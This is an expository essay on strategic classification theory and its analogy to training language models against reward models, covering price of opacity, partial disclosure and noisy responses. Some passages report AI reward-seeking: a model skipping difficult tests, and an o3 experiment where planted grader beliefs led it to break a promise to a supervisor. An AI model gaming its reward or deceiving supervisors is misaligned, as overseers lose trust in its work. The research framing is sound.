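# What a policy knows about its reward model when it sees only sampled rewards

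## Strategic classification, reward models and the assumption of full knowledge

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to win a favourable decision. In the usual example, loan applicants learn which facts about them raise their score, and some change those facts without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Its model, like most later work, assumes that the people being classified know the decision rule exactly.

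Developers train large language models in a superficially similar way. A second model, the reward model, gives each response a score that stands in for human judgement, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A response, like a loan application, can score well for bad reasons. But the policy has no access to the reward model itself. Training supplies one score for each response the policy produces, and any other expectations about what earns reward come from the text it was trained on earlier. How much of the theory carries over therefore depends on what it means for a policy to know the rule that scores its responses.

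### The standard model

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players. The designer publishes a classifier f, which maps any set of features to +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The user starts with features x and may change them to some other point u at a cost c(x, u), which both players know. The user's best response is the point that maximises gain minus cost:

Δ(x) = argmax over u of [ f(u) − c(x, u) ]

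Going from rejection to acceptance raises the first term by 2, so a rejected user moves to the lowest-cost accepted point if the cost is less than 2 and otherwise stays put. A user whom f already accepts also stays put. The designer wants f's label for a user after the move to match the true label for the user's original features, which is given by a target function h. The designer's payoff is therefore the probability that f(Δ(x)) equals h(x). Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it.

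Suppose a bank's applicants repay if they start with at least four credit accounts and default otherwise, and opening another account costs an applicant 0.75 on the scale above. If the bank approves everyone with four accounts, an applicant with two will open two more for 1.5 and get the loan, though the new accounts don't make repayment more likely. The bank does better to require six. Applicants who start with four or five can reach six for at most 1.5, but those who start with three would need to spend 2.25, which is more than the loan is worth to them. The bank now accepts exactly the people who repay, but some of them have to open accounts they don't need.

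This works only because the applicants know they need six accounts. Someone with four accounts who thinks four is enough will do nothing, and the bank will turn away a good borrower. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error that results from hiding the classifier the "price of opacity".

The bank also had to know the applicants' costs. These depended on a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point, a form Hardt and colleagues call separable. They found an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples when costs are separable. They also proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

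### Why the users know the rule

Firms often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues thought this a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Regulation also sometimes requires disclosure. They wanted classifiers that would work about as well in public as others do in secret, so it makes sense to assume an opponent who knows the full rule.

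Convention is another reason for assuming full knowledge. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces the assumption to the literature on Stackelberg games, where the first player customarily announces a strategy. Podimata considers full knowledge useful for finding out what a designer can achieve in the worst case, but "far from the truth" as a description of real applicants. Several models of partial knowledge exist, but none has become standard.

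The argument from leaked decisions supports a weaker assumption than full knowledge. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. Such an effort produces an estimate of the rule, and people who act on an estimate may change their features in the wrong way.

### Training a reward model, and a policy against it

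*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, set out the method that most later systems follow. Contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which produced the starting policy. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of many further prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer was replaced by one that outputs a single number.

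Write r(y) for the score of a response y to some given prompt. Training treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and it adjusts r so as to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 1 in score corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can only ever pin down differences in reward.

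In one of their examples, two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that recent sources were worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer. The label does not record whether this was because of the correct name, the caution or the greater length, so a reward model fitted to many such labels may reward any of the three.

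Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode is over. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper that used the same method on summaries, specifies that the reward model scores only the complete summary and none of the steps along the way. A policy-gradient method then makes the sampled responses more or less likely according to their rewards. The quantity that training tries to maximise, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the usual one, is

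E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and the expectation is over responses y drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

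The penalty had a practical origin. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it partly to preserve variety and partly to stop the policy from straying beyond the range of text where the reward model's scores mean anything. Its effect on the best attainable policy is easy to write down. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum is the starting policy with each response reweighted by its score:

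π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With no penalty, all the probability would go to whichever response scores highest. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give a small example. The starting policy produces one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. At β = 1 the optimal policy still gives the worse response 77% of the time. Lower β to 0.25 and the same formula puts the better response at about 86%.

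### What corresponds to what

Several authors have noted that this resembles a Stackelberg game. Wang and colleagues treat the provider of the reward model as the leader and the language model as a follower that best-responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) assigns the same roles and concludes that reward hacking is the follower's best response to a badly specified reward, not an anomaly.

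| Strategic classification | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| Designer, who publishes the rule | Developers, who train the reward model and choose β |
| Classifier f | Reward model r |
| User | Policy π |
| Original features x | Responses typical of the starting policy π₀ |
| Changed features u | Response y |
| Cost c(x, u) | KL penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| Best response Δ(x) | Optimal policy π* |

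The last row raises a problem, because the formula for π* weights every possible response by its score, including responses that the policy has never produced and the reward model has never scored. Treating a trained policy as if it had reached π* therefore assumes full knowledge again. A loan applicant reads the rule and compares the available moves before making one, whereas a policy produces a response and the training algorithm then changes the policy based on the score. No step in that loop compares moves in advance, unless the policy does something similar while it writes. Garrido-Merchán draws the general distinction between planning, where the model of the situation is known, and learning from sampled interaction, and warns that a correspondence valid for the first may not be usable for the second. The full-knowledge assumption is better justified for Wang and colleagues than for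 most, because their experiments concern methods that consult the reward model while generating a response.

The KL penalty also corresponds only loosely to the cost in strategic classification. Developers choose β, whereas a bank does not decide what it costs to open an account. The penalty also depends on how improbable a response was under the starting policy, which has no fixed relation to effort or dishonesty. A policy that always gives response y incurs a penalty of β · log(1/π₀(y)), which is about 2.3β if the starting policy gave y one time in ten and 13.8β if it gave y one time in a million. The penalty for an exploit, meaning a pattern of response that earns a higher score than its real quality deserves, is therefore small if the starting policy already produced it often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the effect of the penalty, using a separate "gold"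 reward model in place of human judgement. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the score under the reward model used in training but brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

In the standard model, the original features determine the true label h(x), so every move is gaming by definition, although Podimata describes a separate line of work in which some changes, such as studying harder for an admissions test, make the applicant better qualified. With a policy, the response itself is being judged, so changing it can improve it. Changes usually combine gaming with improvement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward model tended to favour long summaries. It preferred improvements that shortened a summary only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human evaluators, and the policies learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length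 lowered people's preference for the policies' summaries by about 5%, but they still chose the larger policy's summaries over human-written ones roughly 65% of the time.

Even the order of play depends on the reward model staying fixed. Some developers retrain it on the policy's new responses, so *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower.

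### Implicit and explicit knowledge

A loan applicant in the standard model can state the rule and predict what it will decide about any set of features. A policy might know its reward model in that sense or in a much weaker one. It has implicit knowledge if its behaviour fits the reward model, whether or not it can predict scores. It has explicit knowledge if it predicts, internally or in what it states, what the reward model will score highly, and can use that prediction in new cases. The same exploit can come from either kind of knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which it could do out of narrow habit without reasoning about reward.

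OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents what looks like implicit knowledge. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The behaviour had come to fit that reward, which scored outputs containing the creature words above outputs to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. But mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply, which looks more like a habit spreading than a prediction of what would score well.

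The best evidence on explicit knowledge comes from an experiment on OpenAI's model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took intermediate versions of the model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader (any process that scores the model) that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to what the grader supposedly rewarded grew during training.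 However, the researchers planted these beliefs, which were false, so the experiment shows a model acting on a belief about its grader but not how accurate a belief it could have formed from its own rewards.

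## Gaming a classifier known only from past decisions

A loan applicant who can't read the bank's rule may still be able to guess at it from which of her friends got loans and roughly what their finances looked like. Two groups modelled this independently at about the same time. Ghalme and colleagues asked how such guesses affect the accuracy of the designer's decisions. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, asked what different communities would learn about the rule and how they would act on it. In both models, people see a sample of scored cases instead of the full rule. This is closer to the position of a policy in training, except that a policy sees scores for its own responses, not other people's.

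### Responding to an estimate

In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, the designer chooses a classifier f and keeps it secret. Users observe m people from the same population, along with f's decision on each, and fit their own classifier f̂ ("f-hat") to these examples. They then make the best response to f̂ as if it were the real rule, while the designer goes on judging them by f. With h(x) again standing for the true label, the designer's error is

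err(f, f̂) = P[ f(Δ_f̂(x)) ≠ h(x) ]

where Δ_f̂(x) is the best response to f̂ of a user who starts at x. If users know the rule, the error is err(f, f), so

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

When the price is positive, the designer would do better to publish the rule.

Two sets of people explain where the price comes from. The disagreement set S contains everyone whose original features f and f̂ label differently, and its share of the population is the usual measure of how good an estimate is. The enlargement set E contains everyone who ends up with a different decision depending on which of the two rules they respond to:

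S = { x : f(x) ≠ f̂(x) }

E = { x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)) }

E can be far larger than S. People who change their features stop as soon as they think they have done enough, so they collect at the boundary of f̂, where a small disagreement can affect all of them.

Everyone in E loses from secrecy. A user who knows the rule gets accepted whenever any affordable change would achieve it, so nobody can succeed in the dark who would have failed with the rule in hand. E therefore consists of people whom the designer would accept under disclosure and rejects under secrecy. Rejecting them is a mistake if they are qualified and a correction if they aren't, which gives

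price of opacity = P(in E and qualified) − P(in E and unqualified) = P(E) − 2 · P(in E and unqualified)

Under disclosure, the designer would have mistakenly accepted the unqualified people in E, so their share can't exceed err(f, f). The price is therefore positive whenever P(E) > 2 · err(f, f). Ghalme and colleagues state this condition as P(E) > 2 · err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁, where f\* is the best classifier available to the designer and ε₁ is the extra error from learning f from limited data. A classifier that is accurate under disclosure has a small err(f, f), so even a modest P(E) makes the price positive.

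### Why a low guess does more damage than a high one

Suppose each person has a single feature, which follows a standard normal distribution. People at 0 or above are qualified, and anyone can raise their feature by up to 2, so the designer sets the threshold at 2. If the threshold is public, every qualified person below 2 moves up to it, nobody below 0 can reach it, and the designer makes no mistakes.

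Now suppose users believe the threshold is 1.9 when it is actually 2. The believed and actual rules disagree only about people between 1.9 and 2, who make up about 0.6% of the population. But everyone between 0 and 1.9 moves only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are because they think they would already be accepted. The designer rejects both groups, which together make up about 48% of the population and 95% of those who are qualified.

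If users believe the threshold is 2.1, nearly all of them go slightly further than they need to and are accepted. The only qualified people who aren't accepted are those between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the population, who think the threshold is out of reach and don't try.

| Threshold users believe in | Share of people on whom f and f̂ disagree | Share of people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.6% | 48% |
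| 1.99 | 0.05% | 48% |
| 2.01 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 2.1 | 0.5% | 4% |

If a guess at the classifier's threshold is too low, everyone who relies on it falls short, however small the error. A guess that is too high deters only people who could barely reach the true threshold, and there are fewer of them as the guess improves. The share of cases an estimate labels correctly is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is to someone who acts on it. Its usefulness depends on whether it is correct, or too strict, at the point where people stop adjusting their features.

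Ghalme and colleagues write that the price of opacity can come arbitrarily close to 1 in this kind of setting if the population is sufficiently concentrated. But their formula cannot exceed one half here, because only qualified people can be wrongly rejected and they make up half the population.

The 48% also depends on users treating their estimates as exact. Someone who knows her estimate is rough can move a little further to be safe. If everyone who moves to 1.9 spends up to another 0.2, a tenth of the full budget, all the qualified people who move are accepted. The designer then wrongly rejects only the 0.6% who thought they didn't need to move.

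### Simulated users and real loan records

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the one-feature case with 5,000 people. They trained the designer's classifier on 4,000 of them, and each of the other 1,000 estimated it from a separate sample of between 4 and 4,096 labelled cases. The price of opacity fell from about 0.5 with the smallest samples to near 0.3 at around 100 cases, then levelled off. By that point, people's estimates already agreed with the classifier about nearly everyone.

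The asymmetry between low and high guesses probably explains this plateau. More data makes the errors smaller, but those on the low side do as much harm as before. In a related simulation with one feature, the price was about 0.35 roughly half the time and zero otherwise. Adding a second feature made the price jump, possibly because only the first feature cost anything to change. A user whose estimate gave the second feature even a little weight could satisfy that estimate at no cost and gain nothing.

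The second experiment used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The designer had to predict whether Prosper's credit grade for a request was B or better, based on six features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When users knew the classifier, the robust algorithm of Hardt and colleagues did about as well as an ordinary classifier does when nobody games it. When users had to infer the classifier from past decisions, the algorithm lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy if each user had few examples, and about 4 points even if each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified users who would have got a loan if the classifier had been disclosed didn't get one.

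With 128 examples, some users changed their features in what looked like arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most went the right way, but many fell short of the boundary. Adding a safety margin by going further in the chosen direction closed the gap only when users had about 1,000 examples and a margin of 10% of their budget. Safety margins work less well here than in the one-feature case, presumably because a user with six features can be wrong about the direction as well as the distance.

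Prosper once had a social network, and in a further simulation users learned only from friends and friends of friends. All but one of one user's contacts had been refused loans, so her estimate of the classifier was badly biased. She changed her features to suit that estimate and was turned down, though she would have got a loan if she had left them alone. Another user was close enough to the threshold to reach it with little effort, but had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much effort.

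The experiment uses real records and friendships but simulates behaviour, assuming that every user fits a linear classifier and acts on it exactly. The labels are Prosper's predictions of default rather than actual defaults, so the experiment measures how well a designer can reproduce a credit grade.

### A designer who expects the errors

Secrecy looks especially bad in these results because the designer also makes a mistake, hiding its classifier but choosing it as though users knew it exactly. Ghalme and colleagues call this designer an "optimistic firm". A designer who accounted for users' errors could benefit from them. Suppose the designer in the one-feature example knows that users always guess the threshold 0.1 too low, and sets it at 0. Unqualified people who try to game the rule stop at −0.1 and fail, while qualified people get in without changing anything, so the designer classifies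 everyone correctly. If the designer published the same threshold, everyone above −2 would reach it, including unqualified people who make up 48% of the population. The price of opacity is therefore −48 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues prove a general version of the positive result. If the designer knows how users' estimates depend on the rule, then with enough labelled examples they can find a classifier that is close to the best possible against those users. Ghalme and colleagues consider this knowledge unrealistic, and it is certainly hard to get when each user has seen different cases. But the result implies that secrecy does harm because the designer can't predict what users will do. It also implies that the price of opacity can be positive or negative, as Podimata also points out. In one of the original paper's simulations, the price stayed negative as users' samples grew,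 even with an optimistic firm.

A designer might also choose what users are uncertain about. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the designer announces several possible classifiers and privately picks one. Users are cautious and change their features only if the result would satisfy every classifier on the list. On artificial data that suited the method, a published linear rule reached 88.4% accuracy and a list of three reached 99.2%. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, for these users, uncertainty about a threshold alone has the same effect as making features harder to change, so it can't raise the best accuracy the designer could achieve. The earlier paper's case for transparency therefore applies to designers who hide the rule and ignore the consequences, not to secrecy in general.

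Some evidence from real people favours secrecy. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Some participants knew only that the app was looking for high income. Others also saw how much each behaviour counted and could try out changes with a calculator.

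The rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants who knew only the target made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent about 14 more texts. Both changes were in the wrong direction, though the estimates are too noisy to distinguish either from zero. Participants who saw the rule changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction, but these estimates are also noisy. Averaged over three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), publishing the rule raised the typical prediction error from $4.00 to $4.93 for a standard rule and from $3.80 to $4.31 for a rule designed to withstand gaming.

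Two differences from the 2021 model limit what we can conclude from the experiment about the price of opacity. Participants in the secret condition had no scored examples, so the experiment compares full knowledge with almost none, rather than with an estimate based on examples. The payment also rose gradually with the score, so nobody could lose everything by stopping just short of a threshold. Reward models also return graded scores, so it is doubtful that the price of opacity carries over to them in its original form.

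### What peers' scores reveal, and what they can't

Bechavod and colleagues study a graded score. The designer uses a linear rule with weights w, so a person with features x gets the score w · x. Members of a group g estimate w from the features and exact scores of peers who haven't changed anything. A group may have too little variety to estimate every weight. If nobody in it has ever had a mortgage, for instance, its members can't learn from their peers' scores how much a mortgage counts toward the score.

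To make this precise, let S_g be the subspace that the group's feature vectors span, meaning every vector that one can build by scaling and adding them. Let Π_g be the matrix that projects any vector onto S_g. Every peer's x already lies in S_g, so

w · x = (Π_g w) · x

The part of w perpendicular to S_g has no effect on any score the group has seen. If v is any vector perpendicular to S_g, the weights Π_g w + v fit all the data perfectly, and more peers from the same group won't narrow the choice. Bechavod and colleagues assume that people choose the candidate with the smallest norm, or length. Since the two parts are perpendicular,

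‖Π_g w + v‖² = ‖Π_g w‖² + ‖v‖²

and the smallest value comes from v = 0. The group's estimate is therefore Π_g w, the projection of the true rule onto what its members have seen.

The best response follows directly. Changing x to x′ costs ½(x′ − x)ᵀA_g(x′ − x), where the matrix A_g records how expensive it is for this group to change each feature and each combination of features. A member chooses x′ to maximise (Π_g w) · x′ minus this cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives Π_g w = A_g(x′ − x), and so

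x′ = x + A_g⁻¹ Π_g w

Everyone in the group makes the same change, whatever their starting point.

One of the paper's examples has three features with weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Each feature takes the same effort to change, and changing one doesn't affect the effort needed to change another. If the designer uses these weights as the scoring rule, members of the first group, who vary only in features 1 and 3, change their features by (2/3, 0, 1/3). Members of the second group, who vary only in features 2 and 3, change theirs by (0, 2/3, 1/3). Both groups raise their scores by 5/9, while someone who knew the whole rule would change all three features and raise their score by 1.

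Two features vary together more often than one is missing, and the projection then divides the rule's weight between them. Suppose that in one group the number of credit accounts and the length of credit history always rise in equal proportion, and that the bank's rule rewards only history, with weights (0, 1). The subspace is the line through (1, 1), and the projection of the rule onto it is (½, ½). If both features are equally hard to change, members put half of their effort into opening accounts, which does nothing for their score, and they gain ½ instead of the 1 they would gain if they knew the full rule. Their estimate still predicts every peer's score perfectly, and it fails only when somebody changes one feature without the other.

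### The minimum-norm assumption

The data do not constrain v, so setting it to zero is an assumption about people rather than something they could learn. Bechavod and colleagues justify this assumption by risk aversion. A change in an unfamiliar direction takes effort and might lower the score, so a cautious person avoids it. Someone with a reason to think otherwise, such as a hunch that banks like mortgages, would choose a different v. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives agents beliefs of this kind.

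The justification also fails when the cost of changing one feature depends on changes to another. In another of the paper's examples, the group knows only about feature 1, but raising feature 1 costs less if feature 2 rises with it. The inverse cost matrix has the rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ¼). Suppose the true weights are (1, −3). The group's estimate is (1, 0), so its members raise feature 1 by ½ and feature 2 by ¼, at a cost of ¼. They expect their score to rise by ½, but it changes by ½ − ¾ = −¼. A cautious person would have accepted a higher cost to leave feature 2 unchanged, but the minimum-norm estimate sets the weight of feature 2 to zero because the group has no information about it.

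Bechavod and colleagues rule this out in some of their theorems by assuming that the effort needed to make changes inside the subspace doesn't depend on changes outside it. They show that without this assumption, a group's true quality can fall even if the designer chooses the rule that maximises total improvement across groups.

They also ran simulations on two public datasets, one of Taiwanese credit-card customers and one of American adults, dividing people by characteristics such as age and education. Groups often improved by very different amounts. In the Taiwanese data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between younger and older people but only 0.05 between education levels. However, the researchers assumed that each group's knowledge was limited to the five directions in which its members varied most, and the simulations don't test whether people's knowledge is actually limited in this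 way.

### Rules that aren't linear

The definitions of S and E, and the condition for a positive price, hold for any classifier. The worked example and the loan experiment use linear rules, and the projection result depends entirely on linearity. Under a linear rule, raising a feature by a given amount changes everyone's score equally, so the scores of a few peers can predict the score of someone with very different features. Because the model has no noise, a group whose features span three dimensions can learn all it ever will from three peers whose features are linearly independent.

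Linear rules also make the best response unusually simple. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, point out that if the cost of moving is straight-line distance, everyone who games a linear classifier moves in the same direction, which for the designer just shifts the boundary. With a curved boundary, people in different places move in different directions, and small rejected regions can disappear because everyone in them can get out. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, consider the difficulty of computing best responses a central obstacle to progress on such classifiers and propose a method for it. That difficulty arises even with full knowledge of the rule. Someone working from examples also has to find the shape of the boundary, and may learn nothing about one region from a score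 in another.

In defence of linear models, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about a complicated rule may be roughly linear even if the rule isn't. This is plausible for someone thinking about a credit score. Such beliefs would make linear models more realistic descriptions of what people will try, but the attempts could still fail.

### More than one attempt

Agents in both models learn from other people's results, change their features once and accept the outcome, but real applicants can often try again. In the one-feature example, people who stopped at 1.9 and failed would need only another 0.1 to pass. If they kept the gains from their first attempt and tried slightly higher, every qualified person would get in. So would the unqualified people who started between −0.1 and 0. They would not have aimed for a threshold of 2 at the outset, but once at 1.9 they would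 gain by continuing. A second attempt would therefore eliminate the wrongful rejections, which were 48% of the population, but wrongly admit about 4%.

This assumes the designer keeps the classifier fixed in the meantime. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn over time and find that the order of play depends on who adapts faster. If the designer updates the classifier more often than agents change their behaviour, the agents in effect move first and the designer responds to them.

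*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who judges a long sequence of people and can change the rule after each one. People don't know the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, much as university applicants know last year's cut-offs, and they respond to a weighted average that favours recent rules. Secrecy again hurts the designer. In the worst case it multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its weight that each rule keeps from one round to the next, so γ = 0.9 gives a factor of ten. In other cases the factor is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same final features. Both results describe the hardest possible sequences of people, for designers who don't randomise, so typical losses could be much smaller.

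Even here, each person makes only one attempt. Shao and colleagues considered agents who learn from their own results, and explained why such agents are hard to model. The standard approach assumes that a learner eventually does about as well as the best single action in hindsight. But each round brings a new person with different features, so the set of changes available also differs and may be very large. There is therefore no fixed list of actions to compare against.

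## Gaming a classifier under prior beliefs and partial disclosure

A loan applicant usually has some idea of what banks look for before she sees any decisions, and a bank that keeps its rule secret may still disclose something about it, such as that it ignores collateral. By combining such hints with her expectations, she can know more than she would from past decisions alone, but she can also be confidently wrong. Four models describe agents in this position. The first gives the agent a prior belief and a truthful hint, the second a noisy copy of the rule, the third a list of possible rules, and the fourth a memory of old rules.

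### A prior and a truthful hint

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, all agents start with the same prior π, which gives a probability to each classifier the designer might be using. The designer has already settled on a classifier h and decides only what to say about it. It announces a set H of classifiers, and the set must contain h. Agents rule out everything outside H and rescale the rest:

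π(h′ | H) = π(h′) / π(H) for every h′ in H

An agent with features x then moves to the point x′ that maximises

P[ h′(x′) = accept ] − c(x, x′)

where the probability is over classifiers h′ drawn from the rescaled belief. Acceptance is worth 1 here, so nobody spends more than 1 to get it. If the designer announces h alone, this is the standard model with full disclosure. If it announces every classifier, it has said nothing. A lender that says it ignores collateral is somewhere in between.

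One of the paper's examples has two kinds of applicant. Two thirds have features x₁ and are qualified, and the rest have features x₂ and are not. Changing x₂ into x₁ costs ¾, and the reverse costs 2. Applicants consider three classifiers equally likely: h₁ accepts only x₁, h₂ accepts only x₂, and h₃ accepts nobody. The designer uses h₁, which is the best of the three under full disclosure.

If the designer announces h₁, unqualified applicants switch because they lose ¾ by doing so and are certain to gain 1. The designer then accepts everyone and is right about two thirds of them. If the designer announces only that the classifier is h₁ or h₂, an unqualified applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance whether or not she switches to x₁, so she stays where she is and the designer classifies everyone correctly.

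Partial disclosure beats full disclosure here, but disclosing nothing would do equally well. With all three classifiers still possible, either set of features has a one-in-three chance of working, so again nobody moves. In another of the paper's examples, full disclosure and no disclosure both fail. Half the applicants are at 0 on a single feature and unqualified, and half are at 0.4 and qualified. Moving reduces an applicant's utility by the distance moved. The real threshold is 0.5, but the applicants' prior gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively.

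| What the designer announces | Unqualified applicants, at 0 | Qualified applicants, at 0.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 | Move to 0.5 and get in | Move to 0.5 and get in | 50% |
| Nothing | Move to 0.7 and get in | Move to 0.7 and get in | 50% |
| The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 | Move to 0.1 and fail | Move to 0.5 and get in | 100% |

After the last announcement, agents give the lower threshold a probability of 2/3. An applicant at 0 stops at 0.1, which is worth 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, because continuing to 0.5 is worth only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An applicant at 0.4 already clears the lower threshold and continues to 0.5, since she needs to move only another 0.1 to be certain of acceptance. This designer plants a low guess that only unqualified people act on, whereas in the model of Ghalme and colleagues, low guesses hurt the designer because qualified people acted on them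 and fell short.

The trick depends on knowing precisely what agents believe. If they had initially given the threshold of 0.1 a probability of 14% instead of 20%, and the threshold of 0.7 the other 6 percentage points, they would give 0.1 a probability of 58% after the announcement. Stopping at 0.1 would then be worth 0.48, so unqualified applicants would continue to 0.5 and accuracy would fall back to 50%.

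### How hard it is to choose a hint, and to use one

Even a designer who knows the prior may be unable to find the best announcement. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* proves that finding it is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even if every classifier is a threshold on one feature. The proof relies on decoys, which are thresholds far above the real one. Adding a decoy to the announcement lowers the probability that agents assign to the real threshold, which reduces how far they will travel to reach it. In the construction, the designer classifies everyone correctly only if that probability is exactly 2/3, which requires decoys whose prior probabilities add up to exactly 1/4. Choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

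The agent's problem can be hard too. With n possible classifiers, she has to choose which of 2ⁿ combinations to satisfy. Suppose she can ask for the way to satisfy any given combination with the least effort. In the worst case, she still needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n such queries to find her best response, even with only two features. The problem is manageable if the classifiers are linear and there are few features. There is also an efficient approximation if passing some tests makes it easier to pass others, as when a student prepares for several mathematics exams. The assumption that agents respond optimally is more believable in these cases than in general.

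Uniform priors make the designer's problem much easier. Suppose agents think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width v. A step of length s inside the range lowers an agent's utility by s and raises the chance of acceptance by s/v. If v is less than 1, every step is worth taking, so anyone who moves goes to the top of the range. If v is 1 or more, no step is worth taking and nobody moves. When agents' range is narrow to begin with, the designer therefore only has to choose the top of the announced range. The best choice is exactly 1 above the point that separates qualified from unqualified people, because then only qualified people find it worth reaching.

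Accuracy counts both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, and secrecy affects them differently. The paper considers thresholds on one feature where the designer's threshold is at least as strict as the true standard. Whatever the prior, full disclosure gives the lowest possible rate of wrongful rejections, and the rate of wrongful acceptances is never higher under complete silence than under full disclosure. As in the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy can cause people to be rejected but cannot cause anyone to be accepted.

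The designer in this model makes one announcement, and agents learn nothing afterwards. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) extends this model to repeated rounds. Agents start with a set of fairness constraints that the designer might have adopted, and they gradually infer which one applies.

### A noisy copy of the rule

Another way to represent partial knowledge is to let agents see the rule with random errors. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) does this with a model called "noisy response", in which each agent aims for a target that differs randomly from the best one. The noise spreads out agents who would otherwise all stop exactly at the rule's boundary, so the population responds smoothly to changes in the rule.

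Noise also affects which rule is best. In the earlier one-feature example, people at 0 or above are qualified, and a public threshold of 2 produces no mistakes. If each person's idea of the threshold is off by a normal error with standard deviation 0.5, about half of the people who move aim too low. A threshold of 0 then does better than a threshold of 2, misclassifying 22% of the population instead of 31%, because qualified people no longer need to move. Jagadeesan and colleagues find more generally that a designer who expects noisy responses should set a less strict threshold than one who expects full knowledge. They note that this also places less of a burden on the people being judged.

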